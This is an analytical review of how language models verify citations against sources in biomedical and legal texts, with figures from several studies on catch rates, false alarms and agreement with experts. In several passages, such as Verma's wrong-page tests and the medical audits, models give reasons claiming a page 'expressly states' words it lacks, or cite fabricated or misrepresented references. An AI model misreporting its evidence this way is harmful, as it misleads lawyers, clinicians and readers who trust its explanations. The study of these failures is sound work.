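Newer models can read a whole article at once, so they might not need retrieval. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested this on medical citations in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, a study for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they compared two methods using citations from the 2024 collection.

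One method gave the model the citation, the paragraph around it and the full cited article. The other extracted the citing sentence, used MedCPT, a medical search model, to retrieve the 50 most relevant sentences from the article, reranked them, and gave the model the top five. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Gemini did best, slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

Gemini's accuracy was 69% with both methods, but it caught 55 of the 220 bad citations (25%) when it read the whole article and 113 (51%) when it read five sentences. Because accuracy was the same, the 58 extra catches came with about 58 extra false alarms. The researchers do not report the false-alarm rates, but if 39% of the test citations were bad, as in the full collection, the rates would be about 3% with the whole article and 20% with five sentences. The two methods also gave Gemini different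 amounts of the citing text, so the length of the source may not explain the entire difference.

The researchers then applied the five-sentence method to 2,898 citations from 2,000 articles that cited the 100 most cited papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection. It flagged 981 citations (34%), and 742 of the 2,000 articles (37%) had at least one flag. At the estimated error rates, about a third of the flags would be false alarms, and Gemini would have missed nearly as many errors as it caught.

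The study also concludes that writers cited 98 of the 100 papers incorrectly at least once. This is weak evidence, because each paper had about 29 citations in the sample. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a paper with 29 sound citations would have a 95% chance of at least one flag.

The human labels are another source of doubt. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on which text belonged to a citation (a kappa of 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but their kappa was only 0.31 on whether the citation was accurate. Later rounds of review probably improved the final labels, but some of the 107 errors that Gemini missed may be citations that another annotator would have accepted. The comparison between the methods is more reliable than either catch rate because both were scored against the same labels.

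A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-Plus either ten selected sentences or the full text of each cited paper, for 222 citations from leading science journals. With the full text, its F1 score rose from 79 to 83 for supported citations but fell from 20 to 11 for citations that misstated the source. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may process long articles more accurately.

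### Searching the cited source or a whole library

All of these methods look for evidence only in the cited source. Other systems search a whole library for evidence. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a system that takes a claim without a citation, searches Semantic Scholar, and uses GPT-4o to report whether the papers it finds support the claim. If another trial did test 5 mg of drug A in people over 75, such a search could correctly find that the stroke claim is true, but a verifier that relied on it would miss that the citation to source 1 is wrong.

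A search of a large library can also find support for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer biomedical questions, then searched PubMed's 24.6 million documents for each statement and attached the top three results as citations. When the model answered from memory, 71% of its answers were correct, and the attached documents fully supported 59% of its statements. When it read retrieved documents before answering, accuracy rose to 83%, but the share of fully supported statements fell to 49%. The researchers point out that a search can find real support for a hallucinated statement.

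A bigger search also gives the verifier more irrelevant text. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a system that searched once was 17 to 29 percentage points less accurate with full evidence stores than with evidence that annotators had selected for the same claims. A library search is still useful for replacing a failed citation, or for telling a doctor whether a claim is true regardless of its citation. A verifier that runs both searches should report the results separately.

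### When the verifier sees only part of the source

Paywalls often leave a verifier with only the abstract. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind CiteCheck, looked for 412 cited papers and found the full text of 81% and only the abstract of another 18%. The collection was mostly biomedical, and three-quarters of the full texts came from PubMed Central, so full texts may be harder to find in other fields.

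The resulting errors depend on the model. Given only abstracts, GPT-5.4 classified 33% of the claims that the abstract supported as lacking enough information. These become false alarms if the system flags every undecided citation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead accepted 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle, which would produce misses.

Abstracts can also cause misses by overstating the results. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An overconfident citing sentence may therefore match the abstract but contradict the body of the article.

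DeepSciVerify tries to limit these errors by having GPT-5.4 judge each claim from the abstract first. If GPT-5.4 is undecided, the system retrieves up to two passages from the full text, and GPT-4 judges the claim from those. In a test of 91 claims, GPT-5.4 decided 61 from the abstract, 57 of them correctly. For the other 30, the passages led to 13 correct verdicts and seven wrong ones. The remaining ten claims stayed undecided, which was the right answer for nine of them.

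Some of the seven may not be real mistakes. The test takes its correct answers from abstracts, so a verdict correctly based on evidence elsewhere in the paper can count as wrong. It is also unclear how much text GPT-4 read, because Sadeghi and colleagues give the passage length as 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in one place and as 3,000 characters in another, which is several times less.

Tables cause trouble even when the verifier has the full article. Doses and counts of side effects often appear only in tables, where a search over sentences will not find them, so the verifier flags a correct number as unsupported. If the conversion from PDF scrambles the columns, a number may end up beside the wrong patient group, which can lead the verifier to miss a citation error. The 2024 citation study excluded citations whose evidence was in tables, figures or supplements, although it describes such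 cases as fairly common. Its retrieval results, and probably the Peer Review Congress results on the same collection, therefore do not cover these cases.

In long court opinions, the main danger is retrieving a sentence that matches the brief exactly even though the court decided the opposite. The sentence may come from a summary of the losing side's argument, a quotation from an earlier case that the court rejects, or a dissent, and the verifier then accepts a bad citation. Giving the model the whole opinion would supply the missing context, but if models perform on opinions as Gemini did on medical articles, they would miss many errors.

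A pinpoint citation directs the search to one page, but if the page number is wrong, a verifier that checks only that page will wrongly mark a supporting case as not supporting the claim. Nobody appears to have compared these methods on court opinions, so the rate of each error is unknown.

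## Judging whether the passage supports the claim

A verifier that has the right passage still has to decide whether it supports the claim. A common test is to put "According to this source" before the claim and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human judges apply this test in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, and most later work uses some version of it. The test compares only the claim and the passage, so a false claim can pass if the source is wrong, and a true claim can fail if the cited source doesn't support it.

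### Full, partial and no support

Take the claim "Drug A reduced strokes by a third and did not increase major bleeding", and four invented passages that a search might return:

| Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strokes fell by a third, and major bleeding did not differ between the groups. | Full support |
| Strokes fell by a third. | Partial support |
| Patients took drug A twice a day. | No support |
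| Strokes fell by a third, but major bleeding doubled. | Contradicted |

Published schemes differ mainly over the last row. Liu, Zhang and Liang used only three classes, and their definition of partial support covers a claim with one supported part and one contradicted part. The passage about doubled bleeding would therefore get the same verdict as the passage that omits bleeding, although a doctor would urgently want to know which it was. The retrieval track at TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, also uses three grades, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). An answer with partial support for every sentence scores the same as one with full support for half its sentences and none for the other half.

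A verifier that can only pass or flag a citation must do one or the other when the passage partly supports the claim, and this choice can matter more than the choice of model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported each claim, using the four verdicts in the table. It saw only the question, the claim and the quotations.

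Claude Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. The share of its claims without a good citation is therefore 2% if partial support counts as adequate and 63% if it doesn't. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures are 2% and 24%. Most of Claude's shortfall in full support came from quotations that were too short. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, full support rose to 85.1% of claims. A verifier that read the whole section would therefore pass many citations that a verifier reading only the quotation would flag.

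### Trained entailment models and prompted language models

Two kinds of model commonly make this judgement. The first is an entailment model, which researchers train on many pairs of texts labelled by whether the first text implies the second. It takes the passage and the claim together as input and returns either a score or a yes or no. It can't be given instructions, so its training data determines what qualifies as support.

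The alternative is to prompt a general language model. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), for instance, gave GPT-4o a statement, the cited passage and one-sentence definitions of full, partial and no support, and asked it to choose one of the three labels. A prompted model can apply whatever definition the prompt contains and explain its verdict, but its answers may change with the wording of the prompt.

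Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025), in *CiteVerifier*, compared the two kinds on general-knowledge questions that take two documents to answer. One question asks whether Liuzhou or Liaoyang had more inhabitants in 2010, and each document gives the population of one city. The researchers checked 100 correct answers by hand and wrote a false version of each. They then tested the verifiers in two ways:

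- With the documents merged, the verifier had to accept a sentence only if they supported all of it. In some trials the researchers had removed one of the two documents or replaced it with an irrelevant one, and the verifier was supposed to notice the gap.
- With the documents separate, the verifier saw one at a time and had to accept it if it supported any part of the sentence.

| Verifier | Catch rate, merged | False-alarm rate, merged | Catch rate, separate | False-alarm rate, separate |
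|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 TRUE (trained) | 80% | 8% | 98% | 61% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 75% | 37% | – | – |
| CiteVerifier (trained) | – | – | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 9% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 16% | 98% | 51% |
| Command R+ | 74% | 8% | 81% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 3% | 84% | 12% |

T5 TRUE, the most widely used entailment model for citations, nearly matches GPT-4o in the merged test but wrongly rejects most good citations in the separate test. It requires full support in both, and in the separate test one document usually supports only half of the sentence. That strictness is useful for checking whether one clinical trial supports a whole sentence about dose and age group, but it causes false alarms when a sentence properly combines two sources.

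The comparison favors T5 TRUE in one way and the language models in another. The researchers used T5 TRUE to filter the answers before choosing the 100 correct ones, which partly explains its low false-alarm rate in the merged test. For the language models, they tried several prompts and seem to report the more successful ones. In the separate test, another prompt raised the share of bad citations that Command R+ caught from 81% to 96%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 4% to 32%. T5 TRUE did much worse in Polish, with a false-alarm rate of 39% in the merged test, because its training data were in English.

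Paying for a larger model may not help much with this step. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and web sources from a report with many deliberately planted errors. The models had to judge separately whether each source was on topic and whether it supported the claim. One claim, for example, called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that covers the series but defines it as an infinite sum. About 79% of the sources were on topic, but only 18% supported their claims.

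When the models judged support, their F1 scores for accepted citations ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 49 times as much per decision. The differences between all eight models were within the margin of error. A human reviewer set the correct answers after seeing verdicts from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and this may partly explain its small lead. On the 115 support questions where the six models disagreed, none of them matched the reviewer's answer more than 67% of the time.

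A correct verdict that a passage supports a claim does not show that the generator used the passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether four entailment models could pick out citations that a generator had added to statements it made from memory. They averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, this is because a generator can write a sentence first and then choose a passage that agrees with it. A reader can still use such a citation to check the claim, but cannot infer from it where the claim came from.

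### Citation recall and citation precision

Verdicts on single citations can be combined into scores for a whole answer. The two standard scores come from a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang. They had people judge the output of four search engines that write their answers with a language model: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Both scores measure the generator's performance, but one of them, citation recall, is easy to confuse with a verifier's catch rate, which papers also call recall.

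Citation recall = (statements that their citations together fully support) / (statements that need support)

Citation precision = (*T*<sub>full</sub> + *T*<sub>partial</sub>) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T*<sub>full</sub> is the number that fully support their statement on their own. *T*<sub>partial</sub> is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when no single citation fully supports the statement but all its citations together do. A writer can therefore combine sources without a penalty.

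Take an invented answer of three sentences:

1. Drug A reduced strokes by a third and did not increase major bleeding [1][2].
2. Patients took it twice a day [1][3].
3. It also prevented dementia and heart failure [4].

Source 1 reports the strokes and the twice-daily schedule, source 2 reports the bleeding, source 3 is about another drug, and source 4 covers dementia but not heart failure.

| Sentence | Fully supported? | Citations that count | Citations that do not |
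|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, by [1] and [2] together | [1], [2] (partial) | none |
| 2 | Yes, by [1] alone | [1] (full) | [3] |
| 3 | No | none | [4] |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. In early 2023, the four search engines averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision, so nearly half of their sentences lacked full support.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with T5 TRUE. Recall works the same way. For precision, a citation counts if its statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations still do. The example above again comes out at 60%.

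The two methods give different precision scores when sources overlap. Suppose the first sentence also cites source 5, a second trial that found the same reduction in strokes. Under the 2023 human rule, all three of the sentence's citations count, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Under the automatic rule, sources 1 and 5 are both irrelevant because either one covers the strokes without the other. Precision falls to 2/6, or 33%, although the writer has only added evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic method overlooks partial support. Its verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

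### Real cases, wrong pages

Legal citations make the gap between topic and support easy to test, because a pinpoint names the exact page that should contain the support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and from briefs, assumed that the originals were sound, and altered them at three levels of difficulty:

- Easy: a citation from an unrelated document replaces the original.
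- Medium: another case cited earlier in the same opinion replaces the original, so the general subject stays close. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs that this requires.
- Hard: only the page changes. A citation to page 105 of a decision might become one to page 112.

Verma kept only the roughly 70% of citations to court decisions that writers had offered as direct support for a legal rule. The model received the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation didn't specify a page. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason. Because the prompt contained the cited text, a failed search cannot explain the errors.

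Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each caught 93% to 100% of the easy alterations. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives the catch rates for four of the configurations, in percent.

| Verifier | Unrelated case (opinions) | Related case (opinions) | Wrong page (opinions) | False alarms (opinions) | Wrong page (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
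|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |

GPT-4o catches the largest share of wrong pages in opinions, but it also flags a third of the sound citations there and half of those in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 is at the other end of the range. Verma notes that it catches fewer wrong pages than the cheaper Claude Sonnet models, but it also raises far fewer false alarms, so part of the difference is that it accepts citations more readily.

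Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, helped without this trade-off. With it, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of wrong pages in opinions, up from 48.5%, and 82% in briefs, up from 64%, while its false-alarm rate fell slightly. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. According to Verma's summary of work by Liu and colleagues at Princeton, search agents, which have to find the page themselves, are also weakest on wrong pinpoints and misrepresented content.

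Verma suggests that briefs may be easier because they state narrower propositions, which makes a wrong page stand out more, but did not test this. Only 145 of the citations in briefs had a pinpoint, so each catch rate for wrong pages in briefs could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark, reports more encouraging results for a different error. A model judge marked citations to legal provisions as correct, wrong or non-existent. Its flags matched a three-person legal team's findings in 91% of the answers compared. It raised no false alarms, so every disagreement was an error it missed. Citing the wrong provision is more like citing the wrong case than the wrong page, and models also do well on wrong cases in Verma's test.

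### Reasons that quote words the page does not contain

Verma read the explanations GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. One test item concerned the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts read a company's optimistic statements together with the warnings around them. The paragraph said the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context" and cited a 1993 decision about bonds for a Trump casino. Verma had changed the page number from 364, which was correct, to 371.

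Page 371 describes the casino's competitors, counting the hotels and stating that "Competition in the Atlantic City casino/hotel market is intense". GPT-5 accepted the citation. It explained that the decision explicitly states that courts must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated", but that statement does not appear on page 371.

About two-thirds of the misses that Verma examined came with this kind of explanation, in which the page supposedly "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to open the decision. Asking a verifier for its reasons therefore offers little protection unless a person or program compares them with the page.

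According to Verma, the models mistake a shared topic for support. A wrong page of the right decision is hard to detect because it usually concerns the same dispute and often the same statute, while an unrelated case is easy to spot. But the models can also miss a substituted case when its topic happens to match. In one brief, the citation for a quotation about courts' power to review congressional districts was changed from *Wesberry v. Sanders* to *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a decision about the Voting Rights Act. The model accepted it, presumably because both cases concern voting districts.

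Memory may also contribute to errors. GPT-5 accepted wrong pages of *SEC v. Chenery* and *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, two Supreme Court decisions that later courts have cited very often, and both of its answers claimed that the page contained the language at issue. It may have relied too much on training data about what the decision supports and too little on the page it was given. Verma did not test this, but comparing results for famous and obscure decisions would be one way to do so.

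### What a stricter prompt gained and cost

Verma then rewrote the prompt to address these failures, telling the model to reject the citation if the paragraph quoted words missing from the page, to judge that page and not the case in general, and to treat a shared topic as insufficient. Verma also told the model not to write "expressly states" unless the page contained the words or a close paraphrase, and added an example of a wrong page from the right case.

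The catch rate for wrong pages rose for every configuration, by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. False alarms rose too, by between 1 and 25 points. These are the results for the same four configurations, in percent, before and after the change:

| Verifier | Wrong page caught (opinions) | False alarms (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | False alarms (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
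| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 | 82.0 → 89.0 | 14.4 → 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 | 54.0 → 77.3 | 5.4 → 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 → 67.7 | 11.0 → 13.7 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 11.9 → 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 → 77.5 | 34.9 → 49.3 | 79.6 → 89.0 | 50.8 → 59.4 |

Suppose a brief has twenty citations, four of them to the wrong page. At these rates, the stricter prompt would raise GPT-5.4's catches from 3.3 to 3.6 and its false alarms from 2.3 to 3.4, which is a poor tradeoff. It would raise Claude Opus 4.6's catches from 2.2 to 3.1 and its false alarms only from 0.9 to 1.1.

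Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms in opinions rose by more than its catches, but it seems too harsh a judgement of Claude. The false-alarm rates also appear to cover all sound citations, including the majority without a pinpoint, so the rate for sound pinpoints alone could be higher or lower.

### How far to trust the pinpoint test

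The errors are artificial, and Verma says that the alterations are a controlled probe and do not reproduce the mix of errors in real drafts. Nobody knows how often a language model drafting a brief cites the wrong page of the right case, compared with citing a case that does not support the point at all. A wrong page is also less harmful than a misstated holding. The test is still useful because it isolates one ability, telling a page that supports a claim from a page that is only on the same subject.

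In a small side experiment, Verma also tested a more damaging error, replacing the cited case with a decision that the cited case had distinguished (explained as not applying) or criticised. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 97% of the distinguished cases and 81% of the criticised ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 74% and 68%. All fourteen configurations caught a larger share of these errors than of wrong pages in opinions, although Verma suggests that these errors may be harder to detect. Each set had fewer than 40 citations, too few to establish which type of error is harder to detect.

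Some altered citations may still support their claims by chance, because a discussion can run over several pages. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers, and they agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Individual analysts' agreement ranged from 70% to 96%. Errors in the labels could explain part of the poor results but not most of them. If 12% of the altered pages in opinions supported the claim and GPT-5.4 with reasoning correctly accepted all of them, its catch rate would be 68% instead of 60%.

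The percentages make this validation look stronger than it is. All three analysts labelled only ten citations from each collection. They also saw the whole cited decision, while the models saw only the cited page, so the analysts and the models were not answering quite the same question. An analyst who found the support on page 364 might reasonably have called a citation to page 371 sound. Verma also did not test any model newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

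### Leaving quotations to a program

Most of the wrong-page items included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a string of words occurs on a page, with very little computation and the same result every time, and a language model is a poor substitute. Even when the prompt told GPT-5 to reject missing quotations, its catch rate rose by only 14 points on items with quotations, compared with 10.5 points on items without.

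A program can also look beyond the cited page. In another item that GPT-5 accepted, the paragraph quoted *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier* on the duty of courts to harmonise a jury's answers and cited page 1467, which is about antitrust. The quotation is on page 1464. If a program searched the cited page and then the rest of the decision, it could report that the quotation is real but the page number is wrong, and give the correct one.

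Exact matching needs some tolerance, however. The quotation from *Dornier* begins "[I]t is the duty", where the brackets mark a changed letter, so a character-by-character comparison would fail on the first word. Zhang and colleagues count a quotation as verbatim if it matches exactly, differs only in capitals, symbols or formatting, or marks a cut in the middle with an ellipsis. By this standard, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were verbatim, compared with 69% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

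The program also needs the correct source for each quotation. In the casino item, the paragraph quoted a later decision, *Rubinstein v. Collins*, which it described as "citing" the casino case. If the words are *Rubinstein*'s own, as they may be, a search for them would also fail on page 364, and the program would flag a sound citation. Verma does not report how often the quotations appear on the correct pages, so the false-alarm rate of string matching on these citations is unknown. A language model could read the sentence and identify the quotation's source before the program runs its search.

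## How model verdicts compare with doctors' on medical citations

Verma altered the legal citations and so knew which ones were wrong. Tests on medical citations usually start from real model answers, where nobody knows in advance which citations are wrong. Researchers therefore ask doctors to judge a sample and report how often the model's verdicts match the doctors'. In one such test, GPT-4 matched a panel of doctors 88% of the time. This is a rate of agreement, and a verifier can reach it while missing half of the bad citations.

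### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe SourceCheckup, a pipeline that audits the sources in medical answers. GPT-4 carries out three of its five steps:

1. **Question.** GPT-4 reads a page from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) or from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, and writes a question based on it.
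2. **Answer.** The model under audit replies in two or three sentences and gives web addresses as sources.
3. **Statements.** GPT-4 divides the answer into separate medical facts, each with enough context to stand alone.
4. **Sources.** A program downloads the pages. It drops addresses that do not work and the roughly 1% of pages that are too long for GPT-4.
5. **Verdict.** GPT-4 reads one statement with one source, decides whether the source confirms the statement, and gives a reason. An answer with four statements and two sources needs eight verdicts.

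A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it. The researchers adopted this rule because they often could not tell which source a model meant for which statement. The rule is lenient, since a misattributed citation goes unnoticed if another source in the same answer supports the statement.

The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers included claims that their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that the earlier GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, citing a source that discussed only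 biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents.

Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the average senior resident on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented their source. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* found that ChatGPT cited better sources in 2026 than in 2024. The share of sources that fully supported the claims they were cited for changed less, and the change could be due to chance.

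### How closely GPT-4 matched the doctors

To test the verdict step, three US-licensed doctors judged 284 pairs from GPT-4's own answers, and their majority view became the consensus. The 2024 preprint reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus on 88.0% of pairs, while the doctors agreed with each other on an average of 85.2%. It concludes that GPT-4 performs as well as experts.

Comparing GPT-4 with the doctors' majority vote is slightly unfair to the doctors, because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes and is easier to match than one person's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81%, 85% and 88% of pairs, and the doctors agreed with each other on 83%, 85% and 88%. GPT-4 is still about level with a doctor, but not ahead.

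Some of GPT-4's 34 disagreements with the consensus may be cases where the right answer is debatable, but the published figures suggest that roughly half were with all three doctors. The doctors dissented from the consensus on 7%, 5% and 10% of pairs. Only one of three people can be outvoted on a yes-or-no question, so they split on about 22% of pairs. If all 34 disagreements had fallen on those pairs, GPT-4 would have matched an average of 2.66 doctors per pair, but it matched 2.54. A disagreement on a unanimous pair instead of a split one lowers the total by two matches, so the gap implies about 17 disagreements with a unanimous panel. This number is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

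The preprint also describes the doctors as scoring whether GPT-4's decision was correct. If they saw its verdict before giving their own, agreement would probably be higher than in a blind test.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. On 100 pairs from Claude v2.1, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors 89% of the time, about the same as on pairs from its own answers. This is mildly reassuring, but total agreement could stay the same even if GPT-4 were lenient towards its own answers, because it would accept more unsupported citations but wrongly reject fewer good ones.

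### The same agreement with different catch rates

Agreement combines a verifier's performance on bad and good citations, weighted by how common each is:

agreement = *bC* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)

Here *b* is the share of citations that the doctors consider bad, *C* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. If few citations are bad, the catch rate barely affects the result. These four invented tests of 200 citations all give 88% agreement:

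| Verifier and test | Bad | Good | Caught | False alarms | Catch rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier, mostly good citations | 40 | 160 | 20 | 4 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Strict verifier, mostly good citations | 40 | 160 | 36 | 20 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Even mix of good and bad | 100 | 100 | 88 | 12 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Verifier that accepts everything | 24 | 176 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

The lenient verifier accepts 176 citations, of which 20 (11%) are bad. The strict one accepts 144, of which four (3%) are bad. Someone certifying citations would much prefer the strict verifier, but the agreement figure gives no reason to choose it. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it identifies the verifier that accepts everything, but it does not give the catch rate.

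SourceCheckup probably caught well over half of the bad citations. GPT-4 judged that 44% of the working links in its answers supported none of the statements, so the doctors' sample probably contained many bad pairs. If half of the 284 pairs were bad, GPT-4 would have caught at least 76% of them, even if all 34 disagreements were misses. The same 88% agreement would be much less reassuring for a published article with mostly sound citations.

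### VeriFact and the limits of expert labels

The largest set of clinician labels comes from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own records. The summaries have no citations, but the task is related because the verifier still has to decide whether a text supports a statement. The system splits both the summary and the records into short statements, then retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the records for each statement in the summary. Llama 3.1 70B labels each summary statement Supported, Not Supported (which includes partial support and contradiction) or Not Addressed.

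Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The statements came from summaries, half of which were the originals by the patients' doctors. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other half from the available notes. The table gives VeriFact's best results.

| Summary | Unit | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the clinicians' final label |
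|---|---|---|---|
| By Llama | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| By Llama | Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| By doctors | Sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| By doctors | Atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |

The paper infers from the first row that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician at this task. But like SourceCheckup, it compares the model with a majority verdict and the clinicians with each other.

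Agreement drops in the lower rows, which shows how much it depends on the text being checked. The doctors had drawn on conversations and ward notes that the research records lack, so the records could not support much of what the doctors wrote. VeriFact also often confused the two negative labels. Merging them raised its agreement on the doctors' summaries to about 79%, still well below its agreement on Llama's summaries.

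Clinicians rarely agreed on which statements were unsupported. Where at least one of the three chose Not Supported, agreement was only 31% to 34%. Including every statement with even one such vote lowers the figure, but it would still have been 100% if the clinicians had always agreed. If the figure is the usual average over pairs of clinicians, all three chose Not Supported for only about 6% or 7% of these statements. Some of the clinicians who didn't choose Not Supported chose Not Addressed, which would also count as a flag. The life-science students who checked biomedical citations for Sarol and colleagues also agreed only weakly on whether a citation was accurate. With this much disagreement among experts, a catch rate depends heavily on whose labels are used.

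The model's verdicts were not entirely stable either. One statement was that taking Ambien (a sleeping pill) instead of methadone had caused a patient's confusion. VeriFact retrieved seven facts, including a nurse's note that the patient had taken the pill and notes in which doctors attributed the confusion to an infection. The verdict was Not Supported when the facts were in order of relevance, but Supported when the same facts were in chronological order. The second verdict was based on the nurse's note, which did not mention a cause. On average, the order made little difference.

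The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. The latest data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. It includes each clinician's labels, so other researchers can calculate catch rates under stricter or looser definitions of a bad statement.

### Med-V1

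Labels like these are expensive. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained a verifier on labels from other models instead. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million PubMed articles, one the article could support and one it could refute. A search model found ten related articles for each claim. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini then voted on how far an article supported the claim, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement).

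This produced 1.5 million examples with written reasons. The researchers used them to train two models of three billion parameters each, small enough to check citations cheaply in bulk.

To test the labels, three annotators with biomedical training judged 100 of the examples and then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. The models' vote matched that consensus exactly in 74 cases, while the annotators' first answers matched it in 54, 57 and 69. The models had an advantage because the researchers had already filtered the examples by whether the models reached a consensus.

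The two versions of Med-V1 chose the right label (support, contradiction or not enough information) 72.8% and 73.2% of the time on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing datasets. Much larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. On MedAESQA, which pairs statements in medical answers with the articles they cite, the two versions scored 74.8% and 73.3%, ahead of GPT-5's 70.3%.

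Doubtful labels may explain part of this clustering. Two annotators reviewed 100 apparent errors by each version of Med-V1. In 68 cases for one version and 71 for the other, the model's verdict was also acceptable or the claim itself was faulty, so true accuracy could be higher than the score. But the annotators reviewed only cases where the model and the label differed, so any case where both were wrong in the same way still counts as correct.

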